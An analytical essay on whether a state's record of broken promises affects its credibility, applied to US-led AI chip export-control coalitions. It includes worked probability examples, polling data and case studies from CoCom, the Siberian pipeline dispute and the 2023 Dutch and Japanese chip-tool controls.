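Shiping Tang took the sceptical argument furthest in a 2005 article. He argued that past actions cannot predict future ones, so leaders who worry about their reputation for resolve belong to an irrational "cult". His reason was anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could enforce promises or protect the weak. Because a government may not survive wrongly assuming that a rival will back down or that an ally will come to its aid, it prepares for the worst whatever their records.

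Plenty of evidence shows that leaders hold the belief Tang criticises. The New Republic reprints a Pentagon memo of March 1965 that weighted American aims in Vietnam as 70 per cent avoiding a humiliating defeat that would hurt the country's reputation as a guarantor, 20 per cent keeping territory from China, and 10 per cent giving the South Vietnamese a freer life. Twenty years later, as War on the Rocks notes, Mikhail Gorbachev named damage to the Soviet reputation as one of the most important objections to leaving Afghanistan. HuffPost points out that, in Press's evidence, decision makers judge their opponents by present interests and power, yet assume that opponents judge them by their past.

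If leaders believe that others judge them by their record, though, that belief affects events even if it is false. A government that thinks others are watching will keep some promises it would otherwise break, and observers who know this can count on it. Concern for reputation becomes one of the state's present interests. When the United States fought in Korea partly to reassure Europe, it gave Europeans real evidence that it would act to protect its reputation, whether or not they needed the reassurance. By the same logic, a president who openly scorned the idea of credibility would be a less dependable partner, even with a record of keeping promises.

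A state that believes its reputation matters can also become more reliable just after it has let a partner down. In May 1975, weeks after the fall of South Vietnam, Cambodian forces seized the American container ship *Mayaguez*, and President Gerald Ford responded with force partly to show that the United States was still willing to use it. A partner that watched Washington cancel an AI agreement might therefore expect unusually generous treatment for a while, which is the opposite of what reputation theory predicts.

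Tang's account does not fully explain where the cult of reputation comes from. Leaders who judged other states purely by present interests would have little reason to assume that others judged them by their records. Tang at least tries to explain this mismatch, which most sceptics do not. Another possibility is that records do influence leaders, in a way the sceptics' method fails to detect.

### Where estimates of interests come from

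Interests are harder to see than tanks. Frank Harvey and John Mitton, whom Henry quotes, write that "Interests are not always obvious". A government may not know its own until it has to choose. Mercer and Press discuss a bully who takes a child's money. The bully has learned that the child prefers paying to fighting, and he learned this preference from the child's conduct.

Press conceded that if a leader used an adversary's history of keeping commitments to work out its interests or power, this would be evidence that reputations matter. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo built their reply to the sceptics on this point. In practice, Press mostly checked whether officials cited past actions as reasons during a crisis. That test would have missed what Argentina's officials had concluded beforehand from Britain's record.

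The two accounts are hard to separate in the Syrian crisis of 2013. The Syrian government used chemical weapons after President Barack Obama had called this a "red line". Obama threatened air strikes and did not carry them out, but Syria agreed to hand over its declared stockpile. The New Republic treats the episode as proof that a present threat backed by real military force was enough. According to NIDS, Harvey and Mitton think the reputation Washington earned in the wars of the 1990s and 2000s influenced Syria. Both can be true, since Syria learned much of what it knew about American power, and the willingness to use it, from those wars.

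A small change to the earlier arithmetic shows what the dispute depends on. Suppose a state's reliability depends on whether its interests favour keeping a given promise, rather than on its fixed character. It abandons its partner in 5 per cent of tests when its interests favour the promise and in 40 per cent when they do not. An observer who starts out 80 per cent sure that they do sees one abandonment, then tries to predict what the state will do in the next test.

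| What the observer knows about interests | Expected chance of abandonment at the next test |
|---|---|
| It can see that they favour the promise | 5% |
| It can see that they do not | 40% |
| It cannot see them, and they never change | 28% |
| It cannot see them, and there is an even chance of a fresh start before each test | 20% |
| It cannot see them, and they start afresh before every test | 12% |

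An observer who can see a state's interests directly does not need its record, as Press says. One who cannot see them, and thinks they last, arrives at the same expected risk of 28 per cent as an observer who believes in fixed character. The middle case halves the influence of the past. The observer's confidence that interests favour the promise is then half of 33 per cent plus half of 80 per cent, or 57 per cent, and the expected risk is 20 per cent.

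The practical disagreement is about how visible a state's interests are and how long they last. A state's interest in defending its own capital is visible to everyone and changes little. Its interest in letting a foreign company buy its best chips depends on prices, elections and lobbying that outsiders only partly see. The state's record should therefore matter more in predicting whether it will allow the chip sales than whether it will defend its capital.

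Scholars have largely moved in this direction. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* described the books it reviewed as a step towards consensus that reputation matters, and credited them with clarifying when it does. NIDS calls this the prevailing view. The newest work breaks the claim into testable parts. Myrick and Wang (2026), in *Today Ukraine, Tomorrow Taiwan*, ask when a reputation for resolve carries from one crisis to another, and identify three assumptions behind the idea. One is that a new challenger reassesses a defender after seeing how it responded elsewhere. The Soviet leaders Hopf studied seem not to have made that reassessment.

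### From threats to promises

Nearly all the evidence from Press and Hopf concerns how enemies judge threats. Henry notes that Press himself saw the need to treat reputation for loyalty separately, and there are at least two reasons to doubt that findings about threats apply to promises.

Promises usually have to last longer than threats. A threat made in a crisis is tested within days or weeks, so the two sides' present interests will decide the matter. A promise to keep supplying chips has to hold for the life of a data centre, probably under a different president. Present interests are a weaker guide over that period, and some of the only direct evidence of what a state will do when its interests change is how it behaved the last time they did.

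Misjudging an enemy also has different consequences from misjudging a partner. A government that wrongly dismisses an enemy's threat may end up at war, a risk The New Republic points out for Chinese leaders tempted to discount American support for Taiwan. It therefore has good reason to ignore an enemy's history of bluffing and look at its forces. A government that wrongly trusts a partner suffers for the mistake, while one that wrongly doubts a partner may lose only the money it spends on a second supplier. A cautious government therefore disregards signs of weakness in an enemy but takes signs of unreliability in a partner seriously.

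The statistical studies of alliance violation fit this reasoning, since they find that treaty-breakers fare worse with later partners. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* also fits it, giving evidence that states with unreliable allies form more alliances to spread the risk. Tang's argument from anarchy offers another reading, in which governments always assume that allies may fail them and so keep a second option from the start. A partner's abandonment of someone else would then change little.

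### What partners would watch in a technology coalition

Current-interest theory predicts that a government considering an American offer on AI will study American trade interests and domestic politics. A Dutch official deciding whether to restrict sales of chipmaking machines would ask how much American firms stand to lose from the controls, whether those firms are lobbying to end them, how many members of Congress would resist, and what the president wants from Beijing. The government would also consider whether Washington has the power to deliver what it offers, such as enough advanced chips for both its own companies and those of a foreign buyer.

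On this argument, a state's record matters only as evidence of its present interests and power. Hornung (2021), in *Afghanistan Withdrawal Says Little About U.S. Commitments Elsewhere*, argues that the grounds for leaving Afghanistan were vastly different from the grounds for other American commitments. A chip buyer would likewise ask why Washington had cancelled another buyer's licence and whether the same reasons applied to its own.

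The two theories agree about many cases, but some hypothetical events would separate them:

| Event | Reputation theory | Current-interest theory |
|---|---|---|
| Washington ends a distant war and leaves an ally to its fate | AI partners trust it somewhat less | No change, unless the decision reveals something about trade or technology policy |
| It cancels one buyer's chip licences during a shortage at home | Other buyers trust it less, and recovery takes years | Other buyers expect cuts in the next shortage, and relax when supply is ample |
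| It has kept every promise, but American chipmakers start lobbying to reopen sales to China | Partners give weight to the good record | Partners expect the controls to loosen and hold back their own |

The last case is the most useful test because partners would be reacting before Washington had broken any promise. If they began relaxing their controls at the first sign that lobbying was succeeding, it would be hard to attribute that to Washington's reputation. Present interests alone could not explain their behavior if they kept their controls until Washington reversed itself, then remained reluctant to cooperate after American policy had returned to normal.

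The cancelled licence is harder to interpret. Outsiders rarely see the debate within an American administration over whether to sell or restrict chips, but they do see which side won last time. Foreign officials who use that result to judge which side is stronger now are studying interests, as Press would advise, but the same evidence would also lower their opinion of American reliability.

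## What partners learn from a particular abandonment

How much an abandonment teaches depends on what a reliable state would have done in the same position. The earlier worked example assumed a serious test, in which a reliable state fails its partner 5 per cent of the time and an unreliable one 40 per cent. Many partners matter less than that to the states that support them. Take one that is poor, distant and expensive to defend, so that even a reliable state would drop it half the time and an unreliable state 70 per cent of the time. An observer who is 80 per cent sure that the state is reliable puts the chance of an abandonment at

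0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.54, or 54 per cent.

If the state then drops the partner, the observer's confidence in its reliability becomes

0.40 ÷ 0.54 = 0.74.

Confidence falls only from 80 to 74 per cent. An observer that is an important partner still faces the original rates of 5 and 40 per cent, so it raises its estimate of its own risk of abandonment from 12 to 14 per cent.

| What the observer has seen | Belief that the state is reliable | Expected chance of abandonment at the observer's own next test |
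|---|---|---|
| No abandonment | 80% | 12% |
| One low-stakes partner dropped | 74% | 14% |
| Three low-stakes partners dropped | 59% | 19% |
| Six low-stakes partners dropped | 35% | 28% |
| One important partner dropped | 33% | 28% |

Small abandonments add up, so that six do about as much damage as one serious one. The Middle East Institute similarly argued that the American withdrawal from Afghanistan might not by itself greatly affect how local partners saw the United States, but would worsen the country's reputation in combination with several other decisions since 2019. Adding up the damage this way counts each decision as separate evidence, though. If a single policy of leaving the Middle East lay behind several of them, observers learned less than they would have from the same number of unrelated decisions.

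People who agree on all of this can still disagree about a real case, because they have to guess how often a reliable state would have done the same thing. They will learn almost nothing from the American departure from Afghanistan if they think any sensible government would have left after twenty years, but a lot if they think a loyal ally would have kept a small force there.

### The withdrawal from Afghanistan

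The Trump administration agreed with the Taliban in February 2020 to withdraw American troops, and the Biden administration carried out the withdrawal. The Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021, far sooner than American officials had expected. Mike Pompeo, who was secretary of state when the United States signed the agreement, was among those who said the withdrawal would damage American credibility with allies.

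Myrick and Marble (2026), in *Foreign Policy Failures and Global Attitudes Towards Great Powers*, found the clearest evidence of damage. The Gallup World Poll was interviewing people in 24 countries when Kabul fell, so Myrick and Marble could compare 17,258 answers from the thirty days before and the thirty days after. Approval of American leadership was about 7 percentage points lower afterwards, partly because Gallup interviewed people in different countries at different times. Comparing people only with others in their own country reduced the gap to about 3 points, and also allowing for existing trends gave 4.7 points, the estimate they prefer. Approval had risen by 12 points when Joe Biden replaced Donald Trump, so the fall of Kabul cancelled a good part of that gain. Approval of Russia and China did not rise.

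The result is solid, but Gallup asked whether people approved of the job performance of American leaders, not whether they thought the United States was reliable. A respondent could disapprove because the evacuation looked incompetent without expecting Washington to break its promises. Only three of the 24 countries (Lithuania, North Macedonia and Turkey) belonged to NATO, and the sample did not include the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Taiwan, on which the chip supply chain depends. Myrick and Marble also leave open how long the effect lasted.

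In early 2022, D. G. Kim, Joshua Byun and Jiyoung Ko ran survey experiments in the United States, South Korea and China, which Good Authority (2023) summarises. They reminded only some respondents of the withdrawal from Afghanistan, and told some that it might let Washington move military resources to East Asia. They then asked respondents how confident they were in American security commitments, including support for South Korea in a conflict with China.

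American respondents who received the reminder expected foreigners to have slightly less confidence in the United States, a statistically detectable difference. The reminder had no detectable effect on South Korean or Chinese respondents, whether they were asked about American allies in general or South Korea in particular. South Korean and Chinese respondents who also read that Washington might shift resources to their region were more confident than those who did not, although the difference among South Koreans was not statistically significant for a conflict within the next ten years.

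The Americans wrongly assumed that others judge them by their past, the same mistake that the sceptics attributed to leaders. The experiment is weaker evidence that the withdrawal did no harm, because the South Koreans who received no reminder had also seen the pictures from Kabul a few months before. Reminding people of a famous event can show whether it is on their minds when they judge a promise, but not how far it lowered their confidence when it happened.

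The gain from the message about resources has a simple explanation in the terms of the worked example. Suppose that leaving a low-stakes partner frees enough troops and money to cut the chance of abandoning an important one from 5 to 3 per cent for a reliable state and from 40 to 35 per cent for an unreliable one. The observer is now only 74 per cent sure that the state is reliable, but its expected risk is

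0.74 × 0.03 + 0.26 × 0.35 = 0.11, or 11 per cent.

That is slightly below the 12 per cent it started with. The state's reputation has fallen, while the credibility of its promise to this observer has risen.

China's public statements also differed from its observers' assessments. State media warned Taiwan that its defence would "collapse in hours" in a war and that American forces would not come, according to Duck of Minerva's *Will Afghanistan Hurt U.S. Credibility?* (2021). But *Inconsequential setback* (2024), a study of how Chinese observers interpreted the withdrawal from Afghanistan, found that their view of American credibility in the Indo-Pacific hardly changed. They attributed the withdrawal to a lack of American resolve but did not extend that judgement to other commitments. This fits the earlier finding that a state's record matters less when the issue changes. It is harder to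 reconcile with the simplest reputation theory, which predicts that observers who see a lack of resolve in one case will expect it in others.

Polls of allied publics support the same conclusion. Pew Research Center (2022) found that a median of 79 per cent of people in 17 countries called the United States a reliable partner, less than a year after Kabul fell. Since 2021 the share had risen by 25 points in South Korea and 11 in Germany. A median of 51 per cent thought leaving Afghanistan was the right decision, although 57 per cent thought Washington had handled it badly. By then, however, Russia had invaded Ukraine, and Western publics had watched the United States organise support for a country that was not its treaty ally. The rise therefore shows only that any harm from the withdrawal was small enough for other events to outweigh within months.

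A contributor to proceedings published by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022) judged that other concerns did more than the withdrawal to shape allied views of American credibility. In this account, the American shift towards Asia and Trump's transactional approach had shaken European confidence. Allies in the Indo-Pacific worried about the regional military balance and about how vulnerable the United States had become to Chinese and North Korean nuclear weapons.

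Afghanistan is nevertheless an easy case for the sceptics, because it had no defence treaty with the United States and most American allies had no wish to stay there. Good Authority notes that India and other countries close to Afghanistan may have drawn harsher conclusions than South Korea did.

### Loyalty to others and reliability for oneself

Henry offers an explanation for why allies so often tolerate the abandonment of someone else. He argues that an ally watches Washington's other relationships for evidence that American interests match its own, rather than for signs of loyal character. In his account, an ally is reliable when it poses no risk of abandonment or entrapment.

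He illustrates this with a state whose two allies are attacked at the same time, when it has the forces to save only one. Each ally badly wants the state to be disloyal to the other. In the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55, the allies that wanted Washington to restrain the Nationalists were asking for a milder form of the same disloyalty. In his later book, *Reliability and Alliance Interdependence*, Henry adds that Washington can use such episodes deliberately to show its other allies which behaviour it will not support.

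Observers sometimes disagree about whether a state has been disloyal. Henry quotes an official American memo from 1961 that noted a "wide discrepancy" between the American and Nationalist readings of their treaty. The memo warned that this would force Washington either to risk war or to back away from "a real or implied commitment". Partners in AI will have the same problem, because few agreements on chips or models specify exactly what each side owes.

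European reactions to the American withdrawal from Vietnam fit Henry's argument. American presidents had kept fighting there partly to reassure European allies. But according to Good Authority, Ronald Krebs and Jennifer Spindel found that those allies largely welcomed the withdrawal because they thought it would leave the United States with more money and attention for defending them.

Michael Hunzeker and Mark Christopher interviewed more than 100 experts on Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States to study how American allies would respond to four outcomes of a Chinese attempt to take Taiwan, with and without American intervention. According to Small Wars Journal's *Book Review* (2026), they concluded that the allies care more about Washington's ability to protect them than about its willingness to defend Taiwan. If China attacked, the allies would probably move closer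 to the United States even if it had not intervened, provided that it still had the forces to help them.

These were opinions about a hypothetical war, and many South Korean experts were unwilling to discuss it. Experts whose countries have no alternative to American protection also have a reason to say they would keep relying on it. For AI, the loss of Taiwan would have effects far beyond America's reputation. It would put the factories that make most of the world's advanced chips under Chinese control or out of action, and buyers would face a shortage whatever they thought of the United States.

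A chip shortage creates a commercial version of Henry's example, because each foreign buyer benefits if the supplier drops another. A Gulf state might be glad to receive processors that Washington had promised to another buyer, but it would also have learned how Washington behaves in a shortage. Whether it then trusted the United States less would depend on how high a priority it thought it was.

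Henry's theory combines the two schools. He agrees with the sceptics that a state's interests decide whether it stands by its allies, but he thinks its conduct towards one ally is useful evidence of those interests to another. On this theory, when Washington abandons an ally, a partner that expects to want the same things as Washington has less reason to worry than one whose interests overlap with American ones only on chips.

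### A president's reputation or a country's

The inference also depends on whom observers hold responsible. In 2018 Jonathan Renshon, Allan Dafoe and Paul Huth proposed that reputations attach to whoever has influence over the decision. Their survey experiments on resolve found that people used both a country's record and its leader's record, and gave more weight to the leader's record when the leader had more control. Danielle Lupton argued in *Reputation for Resolve* (2020) that leaders acquire personal reputations through what they say and do early in office, drawing partly on Khrushchev's view of Eisenhower and Kennedy.

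If they are right, the legal form of an American promise on AI matters. A president can change most chip licensing rules without Congress, so foreign governments should judge a promise based on those rules largely by the president's own conduct. A promise written into a statute depends on many more people, so the country's longer record is a better guide to it.

Polls after the fall of Kabul show that people judged Biden separately from the United States. Between 2021 and 2022, confidence in Biden fell in nearly every country polled, while in many of them more people saw the United States as a reliable partner. Among Canadians who thought Washington had handled the withdrawal well, 75 per cent trusted Biden in world affairs, compared with 54 per cent of those who thought it had not. People who already disliked Biden may have judged the withdrawal more harshly, but the figures suggest that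 much of the blame fell on him.

Blame placed on a president should end with the presidency, and allies acted on this hope during Trump's first term. Robert Kelly explains in *My Latest for Foreign Affairs* that he and Paul Poast wrote in 2022 that allies had tolerated Trump's treatment of them and had not hedged, judging by the military doctrine, defence spending and alignments of Japan, South Korea, France and Germany. Kelly and Poast now argue that allies can no longer act on that hope, because Trump's re-election and his hold on the Republican party have persuaded them that hostility to allies is a lasting feature of one of the two governing parties. Even if voters sometimes elect a president who values alliances, the next one may not, so American promises are doubtful whoever governs.

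The worked example shows how far this argument reaches. Imagine a promise that has to survive one serious test in each of three presidential terms. A dependable president abandons the partner in 5 per cent of tests and an undependable one in 40 per cent. If partners expect every president to be dependable, the promise has an 86 per cent chance of lasting:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.86.

Now suppose that a dependable president is in office, but that each of the next two elections is equally likely to produce either kind. The average chance of keeping the promise in a later term is 77.5 per cent, so the result is

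0.95 × 0.775 × 0.775 = 0.57.

With an undependable president in office today, it would be 36 per cent. Alternation therefore damages long promises badly, even when a friendly president makes them. Who is president still matters, especially for a promise that faces only one test before the next election, where the figures are 95 per cent with a dependable president and 60 per cent with an undependable one. A government that shared Kelly and Poast's view could still make short agreements with a president it trusted, but it would be most cautious about a data centre that needs American chips for a decade.

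By their own account, their forecast has not yet come true. Writing in 2025, they found that allies had still not broken with Trump, although he had talked of annexing Canada and demanded large investments from Europe and Asia. They expect hedging to become noticeable over about ten years. They attribute allied patience so far to the expense of replacing American satellites, intelligence and command systems, and to public habits formed under American protection. Current-interest theorists would give much the same explanation and might add that these reasons could last longer than ten years. We could tell the two theories apart only if allies began to hedge while still depending on the United States as much as before.

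### Whether distrust crosses fields

A partner in an AI coalition has to decide whether a state's broken promise about troops or trade makes its promises about chips less credible. George Downs and Michael Jones argued in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (2002) that a state has several reputations, each for a different kind of agreement. In their account, breaking one agreement lowers confidence only in others that could become harder to keep for the same reasons and that the state values no more than the one it broke.

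The first condition explains why partners can learn little about chip exports from the US withdrawal from Afghanistan. Casualties, expense and weariness with the war drove that withdrawal, and none of these affects an export licence. Tariffs are better evidence, because a government that raises them on its allies to protect domestic industry, or to gain leverage in other negotiations, may withhold chips for the same reasons. The US left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 after a change of president, and such a change threatens almost any commitment that a president can end alone.

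Under the second condition, a state that breaks a promise it hardly valued gives no sign that it would break one it values highly, but breaking a highly valued promise casts doubt on those it values less. Partners therefore have to estimate how much Washington values its AI agreements compared with the promise it has just broken.

Observers are rarely certain that two fields are separate. Suppose that a chip buyer sees the United States abandon an important military partner and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the same trait governs its conduct on chips. The buyer's confidence in American reliability on chips becomes

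0.30 × 0.33 + 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.66.

Its expected chance of abandonment rises from 12 to 17 per cent, rather than to 28. If Washington had dropped only a low-stakes military partner, the chance would rise to 13 per cent, too small a change for most buyers to act on.

Distrust can also spread from one policy field to another without partners judging a state's character. Preble, Grieco and Ashford surveyed foreign policy experts in 26 allied and partner countries for the Stimson Center, an American think tank, in April and July 2025, and interviewed others in person. In *Fit for Purpose?*, they conclude that allies usually go along with American requests outside their own regions to keep American support within them. One of their examples is the Biden administration's pressure on European allies to restrict semiconductor exports to China, which went against the Netherlands' economic interests.

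On this view, governments adopt chip controls partly in exchange for military protection. If a government stops believing in the protection, it has less reason to keep the controls, even if its opinion of American conduct on chips has not changed. This can happen even if states have separate reputations in different fields, as Downs and Jones argue, because the bargain links the two fields. Doubts about NATO could therefore weaken export controls in Europe, while abandoning a distant partner would not weaken them if it affected nobody's protection.

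### Trust in the United States in 2026

Trust in the United States has fallen much further since 2022 than it did after the withdrawal from Afghanistan. Pew Research Center's *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (2026) is based on interviews with 42,151 people in 36 countries between 8 February and 13 May 2026. The shares below, from Pew's *In middle-income nations, most say the U.S. interferes in other countries’ affairs* (2026), are of people who called the United States a somewhat or very reliable partner to their country.

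| Country | 2021 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 80% | 88% | 41% |
| Germany | 72% | 83% | 39% |
| United Kingdom | 72% | 82% | 49% |
| Canada | 68% | 83% | 35% |
| Australia | 63% | 79% | 37% |
| Japan | 76% | 76% | 59% |
| South Korea | 58% | 83% | 57% |
| Singapore | 69% | 68% | 51% |
| Hungary | no data | 59% | 65% |
| Israel | no data | 83% | 87% |

All these publics could see how Washington treated Ukraine and other partners. Yet trust fell by 47 points in the Netherlands and 17 in Japan, and did not fall in Hungary or Israel. That pattern fits Henry's idea that people ask whether American policy suits their own country. Many also had direct grievances. Only 8 per cent of Germans and 15 per cent of Japanese approved of Trump's handling of tariffs, and the share of Dutch people who thought the United States took account of interests like theirs fell from 40 per cent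 in 2023 to 11 per cent.

Some of the decline may be temporary. Most or all of the interviews in every country took place after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, and Pew Research Center found signs that opinion in some countries worsened as the war went on. The interviews ended before Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models in June, so the figures don't reflect that decision.

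Other European polling points in the same direction. *Are the United States and Europe still allies?* (Sukin et al.) reports the first results of a five-year project by researchers at Charles University in Prague and the London School of Economics. Both allied and rival publics increasingly thought that the United States would fail to honour its NATO obligations. The results appeared after Washington halted military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine in 2025, but the timing alone cannot separate the effect of that decision from the effect of American threats to leave Europeans who "don't pay" undefended.

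The experts surveyed by Preble and colleagues had different worries. Almost two-thirds agreed that alliance with the United States made it harder to do business with China. Respondents in the Indo-Pacific feared that Washington would pull them into a war over Taiwan, and also that it would make a deal with Beijing at their expense. European respondents worried mainly about abandonment. Because the researchers found respondents through colleagues' recommendations, the percentages do not represent all foreign policy experts in those countries. The written answers are more useful, since they give reasons a government might resist an American request on technology even if it expected Washington to keep its word.

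Public opinion polls are a weaker guide to what governments will do. Pew's respondents were judging the United States as a partner in general, and few were probably thinking of chip licences. Their answers also change with their opinion of the president, whereas a trade ministry has to consider suppliers, contracts and the risk of American retaliation. In seven of the nine EU countries in Pew's table, fewer than half of respondents called the United States reliable, yet the EU had signed the undemanding Pax Silica declaration by June.

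Jervis and his co-authors say in *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* that scholars know too little about the psychology of the people who judge a state's reputation. The problem is greater here because survey respondents are seldom the officials who make the decisions.

Public opinion can still limit a government once voters care about the issue. Myrick and Marble cite a study in which Benjamin Goldsmith and Yusaku Horiuchi found that foreign opinion of the United States after the 2003 invasion of Iraq affected other countries' policies towards it. Few voters will follow a dispute over lithography machines, but many more would notice if an American decision switched off an AI service they used at work.

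## Export-control and supply-chain coalitions

A government that joins an export-control coalition orders its own companies to turn away customers. China bought 29 per cent of ASML's machines by value in 2023, or about 6.4 billion euros' worth, according to the company's annual results. Some of the sales that controls block are lost permanently, because a Chinese chipmaker that cannot buy abroad has a strong reason to pay a local firm to develop a substitute.

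The new member also risks retaliation. In July 2023, Beijing began restricting exports of minerals that chipmakers need, and in December 2024 it banned some sales to the United States (Kozlowskyj 2026, *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China*). According to the Hungarian Institute of International Affairs (HIIA 2026), China used its dominance of rare earths as leverage by imposing new controls in April and October 2025.

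A partner that joins export controls gives up sales in the hope that a rival will go without the technology for years. The coalition's leader has the most influence on whether that happens because it usually has the most to sell. Washington could let American companies take the orders that its partners turned down, or it could trade the controls away in a bargain with Beijing after its partners had lost sales.

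### The condition for joining

Let B be what the partner gains if the controls hold, C what joining costs it, and r the chance that the leader holds to them. Staying out brings nothing and costs nothing. Joining is worth rB − C on average, so the partner should join if

r > C/B.

With B at 10 and C at 6, the threshold is 60 per cent. If the leader can impose a penalty F on refusers, the partner compares rB − C with −F and should join if

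r > (C − F)/B.

A penalty of 4 lowers the threshold to 20 per cent. A partner facing that penalty will join even if it thinks the leader has only a 25 per cent chance of keeping its commitments, so its membership is not evidence that it trusts the leader.

The leader's record affects r. An observer who starts out 80 per cent sure that the leader is reliable can use the figures from the first worked example to calculate the chance that the leader passes one serious test, or two in a row.

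| What the partner has seen | Leader holds through one test | Leader holds through two tests |
|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 88% | 79% |
| One abandonment | 72% | 54% |
| Two abandonments | 62% | 39% |

With a threshold of 60 per cent, a partner that needs the controls to survive only one test would join in every row. If it needs them to survive two, a single abandonment would keep it out. Controls on chipmaking tools take years to have their full effect, so the right-hand column is probably more realistic. With the penalty of 4, however, the partner would join regardless of the abandonments it had seen.

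The formula assumes that the controls fail without this particular partner. That is roughly true of the Netherlands and the most advanced lithography machines, but a smaller supplier may be tempted to rely on others' controls. If the controls would achieve half their benefit without it, joining adds only half of B and the threshold doubles to 120 per cent, so the partner would not join even if the leader were certain to hold. The penalty lowers the threshold to 40 per cent.

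Partners can also leave. If a partner can recover 2 of its 6 by reopening sales after the leader fails, the threshold falls from 60 per cent to (6 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 50 per cent. A government that fears American unreliability therefore has a reason to keep its controls in rules that ministers can change quickly, but this also makes it a less dependable partner.

### CoCom and the Soviet pipeline

The United States led an export-control coalition for most of the Cold War. From 1949 the members of the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, kept common lists of weapons, nuclear materials and industrial goods that they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. Most NATO countries and Japan belonged. CoCom met in Paris and operated without a treaty. A member that wanted to sell a listed item had to ask for an exception, which any other member could block.

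The Battle Act, which Congress passed in 1951, threatened to cut off aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. In 1957 Britain dropped the stricter list that CoCom members had applied to China since the Korean War, and other members followed. The United States kept its own total embargo on China but did not use the Act to cut off aid to these countries. Britain dropped the list because it wanted the trade, and it had no reason to think that Washington would weaken its own controls.

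CoCom also outlasted the American withdrawal from Vietnam, which fits the view that distrust rarely spreads from military matters to trade. American conduct on export controls did more harm. In *Economic Containment* (1992), the political scientist Michael Mastanduno argued that American leadership of CoCom weakened during the 1970s partly because Washington, then pursuing better relations with Moscow, became a leading user of exceptions to the controls. This made it hard for Washington to hold other members to rules it was relaxing for its own exporters.

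The 1982 dispute was more serious. Western European governments had agreed to help build a pipeline to bring them Siberian gas, and their companies had contracts to supply turbines and compressors. After the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Ronald Reagan barred American companies from selling oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. On 18 June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to foreign firms that made equipment under American licences.

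The allies refused to comply. France ordered the French subsidiary of the American firm Dresser to ship its compressors, and Britain, using a law against foreign interference in its trade, ordered companies to honour their contracts. Washington punished the firms by denying them American goods, but Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November, less than five months after extending them. The allies had agreed to little more than joint studies of trade with the Soviet bloc.

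The Europeans resisted mainly because they wanted the gas and the jobs, and many did not share Reagan's belief that blocking the pipeline would help Poland. Doubts about American staying power mattered less. If B was only 4 to them and C was 8, the threshold was 200 per cent, which no leader could meet. Even with a leader certain to hold, the penalty would have had to exceed 4. European leaders did complain about one inconsistency. Reagan had lifted an embargo on American grain sales to the Soviet Union in April 1981, so American farmers could sell to the Soviets while European engineers were expected not to.

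### The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023

The United States restricted sales of American chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, before its partners had agreed to anything. Lam Research, one of the largest American toolmakers, told investors to expect to lose $2 to $2.5 billion in revenue in 2023. By accepting that loss, the United States gave its partners some evidence that it meant to keep the controls in place. The restrictions also gave American toolmakers a strong reason to lobby for matching Japanese and Dutch controls, since their rivals in those countries could otherwise take the lost sales.

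The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023. Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its control list from 23 July. The Netherlands, which had kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019, required export licences from 1 September for the more advanced models of the older deep ultraviolet machines and for some other tools. Neither government named China in its announcement, and Japanese ministers denied targeting any one country. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, writes that some policymakers and business leaders in Tokyo feared provoking Beijing and hurting Japanese firms with many Chinese customers.

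ASML lost less than the headline figures suggest. In January 2024 the company expected the Dutch and American restrictions to cut its Chinese sales by 10 to 15 per cent from the 2023 level, or roughly 0.6 to 1 billion euros a year. Instead, China's share of its machine sales rose to about 41 per cent in 2024, because Chinese chipmakers bought large numbers of the older machines they could still get. A government can comply fully with a narrow control while its leading firm does record business with the target country. The Dutch government may therefore have needed little assurance to join, and its decision is weak evidence of how far it trusted Washington.

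The penalty for refusing came mainly from the reach of American law. Under the foreign direct product rule, American export controls apply to some goods made entirely abroad if the maker used American technology. For example, according to Compute Law Blog, a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan with American design software for a Chinese customer needs an American licence. Because American firms dominate design software, few advanced chips fall outside the rule.

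In December 2024 Washington extended its export controls to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment. It exempted Japan, the Netherlands and other countries with comparable controls, but not South Korea or Taiwan. Governments that adopted their own controls could thus decide on their companies' licences themselves instead of leaving the decision to American officials. The Dutch had already shown that they valued this authority when, in September 2024, they began to require their own licences for two older ASML models whose sales Washington had been restricting directly.

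European governments defied similar American rules in 1982, but no government has ordered ASML or TSMC to ignore the current ones. This is partly because neither company could easily replace its American components and software. Washington also negotiated with one capital at a time. According to the Washington International Trade Association, the United States dealt directly with The Hague rather than through Brussels because a divided Europe is easier to manage.

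ASML's complaints resembled those over grain. In December 2022 its chief executive, Peter Wennink, told the Dutch newspaper *NRC* that the company had already made sacrifices. He found it odd that American firms could sell advanced chips to Chinese customers while ASML could sell them only older machines. Washington was then still allowing American companies to sell AI chips modified to stay under the limits, and three years later it went much further in allowing sales.

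### Washington's changes of course on chips

American controls on chip sales to China tightened steadily from 2022 to 2024. The October 2023 rules, for example, extended licence requirements for chipmaking equipment to 21 other countries under an American arms embargo, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Policy then changed direction several times in under two years.

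| Date | American decision |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, which stops its sales |
| July 2025 | Tells Nvidia that it will grant the licences |
| August 2025 | Agrees to take 15 per cent of Nvidia's and AMD's revenue from such sales |
| December 2025 | Announces sales of the much stronger H200 in exchange for a 25 per cent fee |
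| January 2026 | Puts the H200 policy into a formal rule |
| May 2026 | Confirms that Chinese-owned firms outside China still need licences |
| November 2026 | Extends licensing to data centres that sell computing power to Chinese companies |

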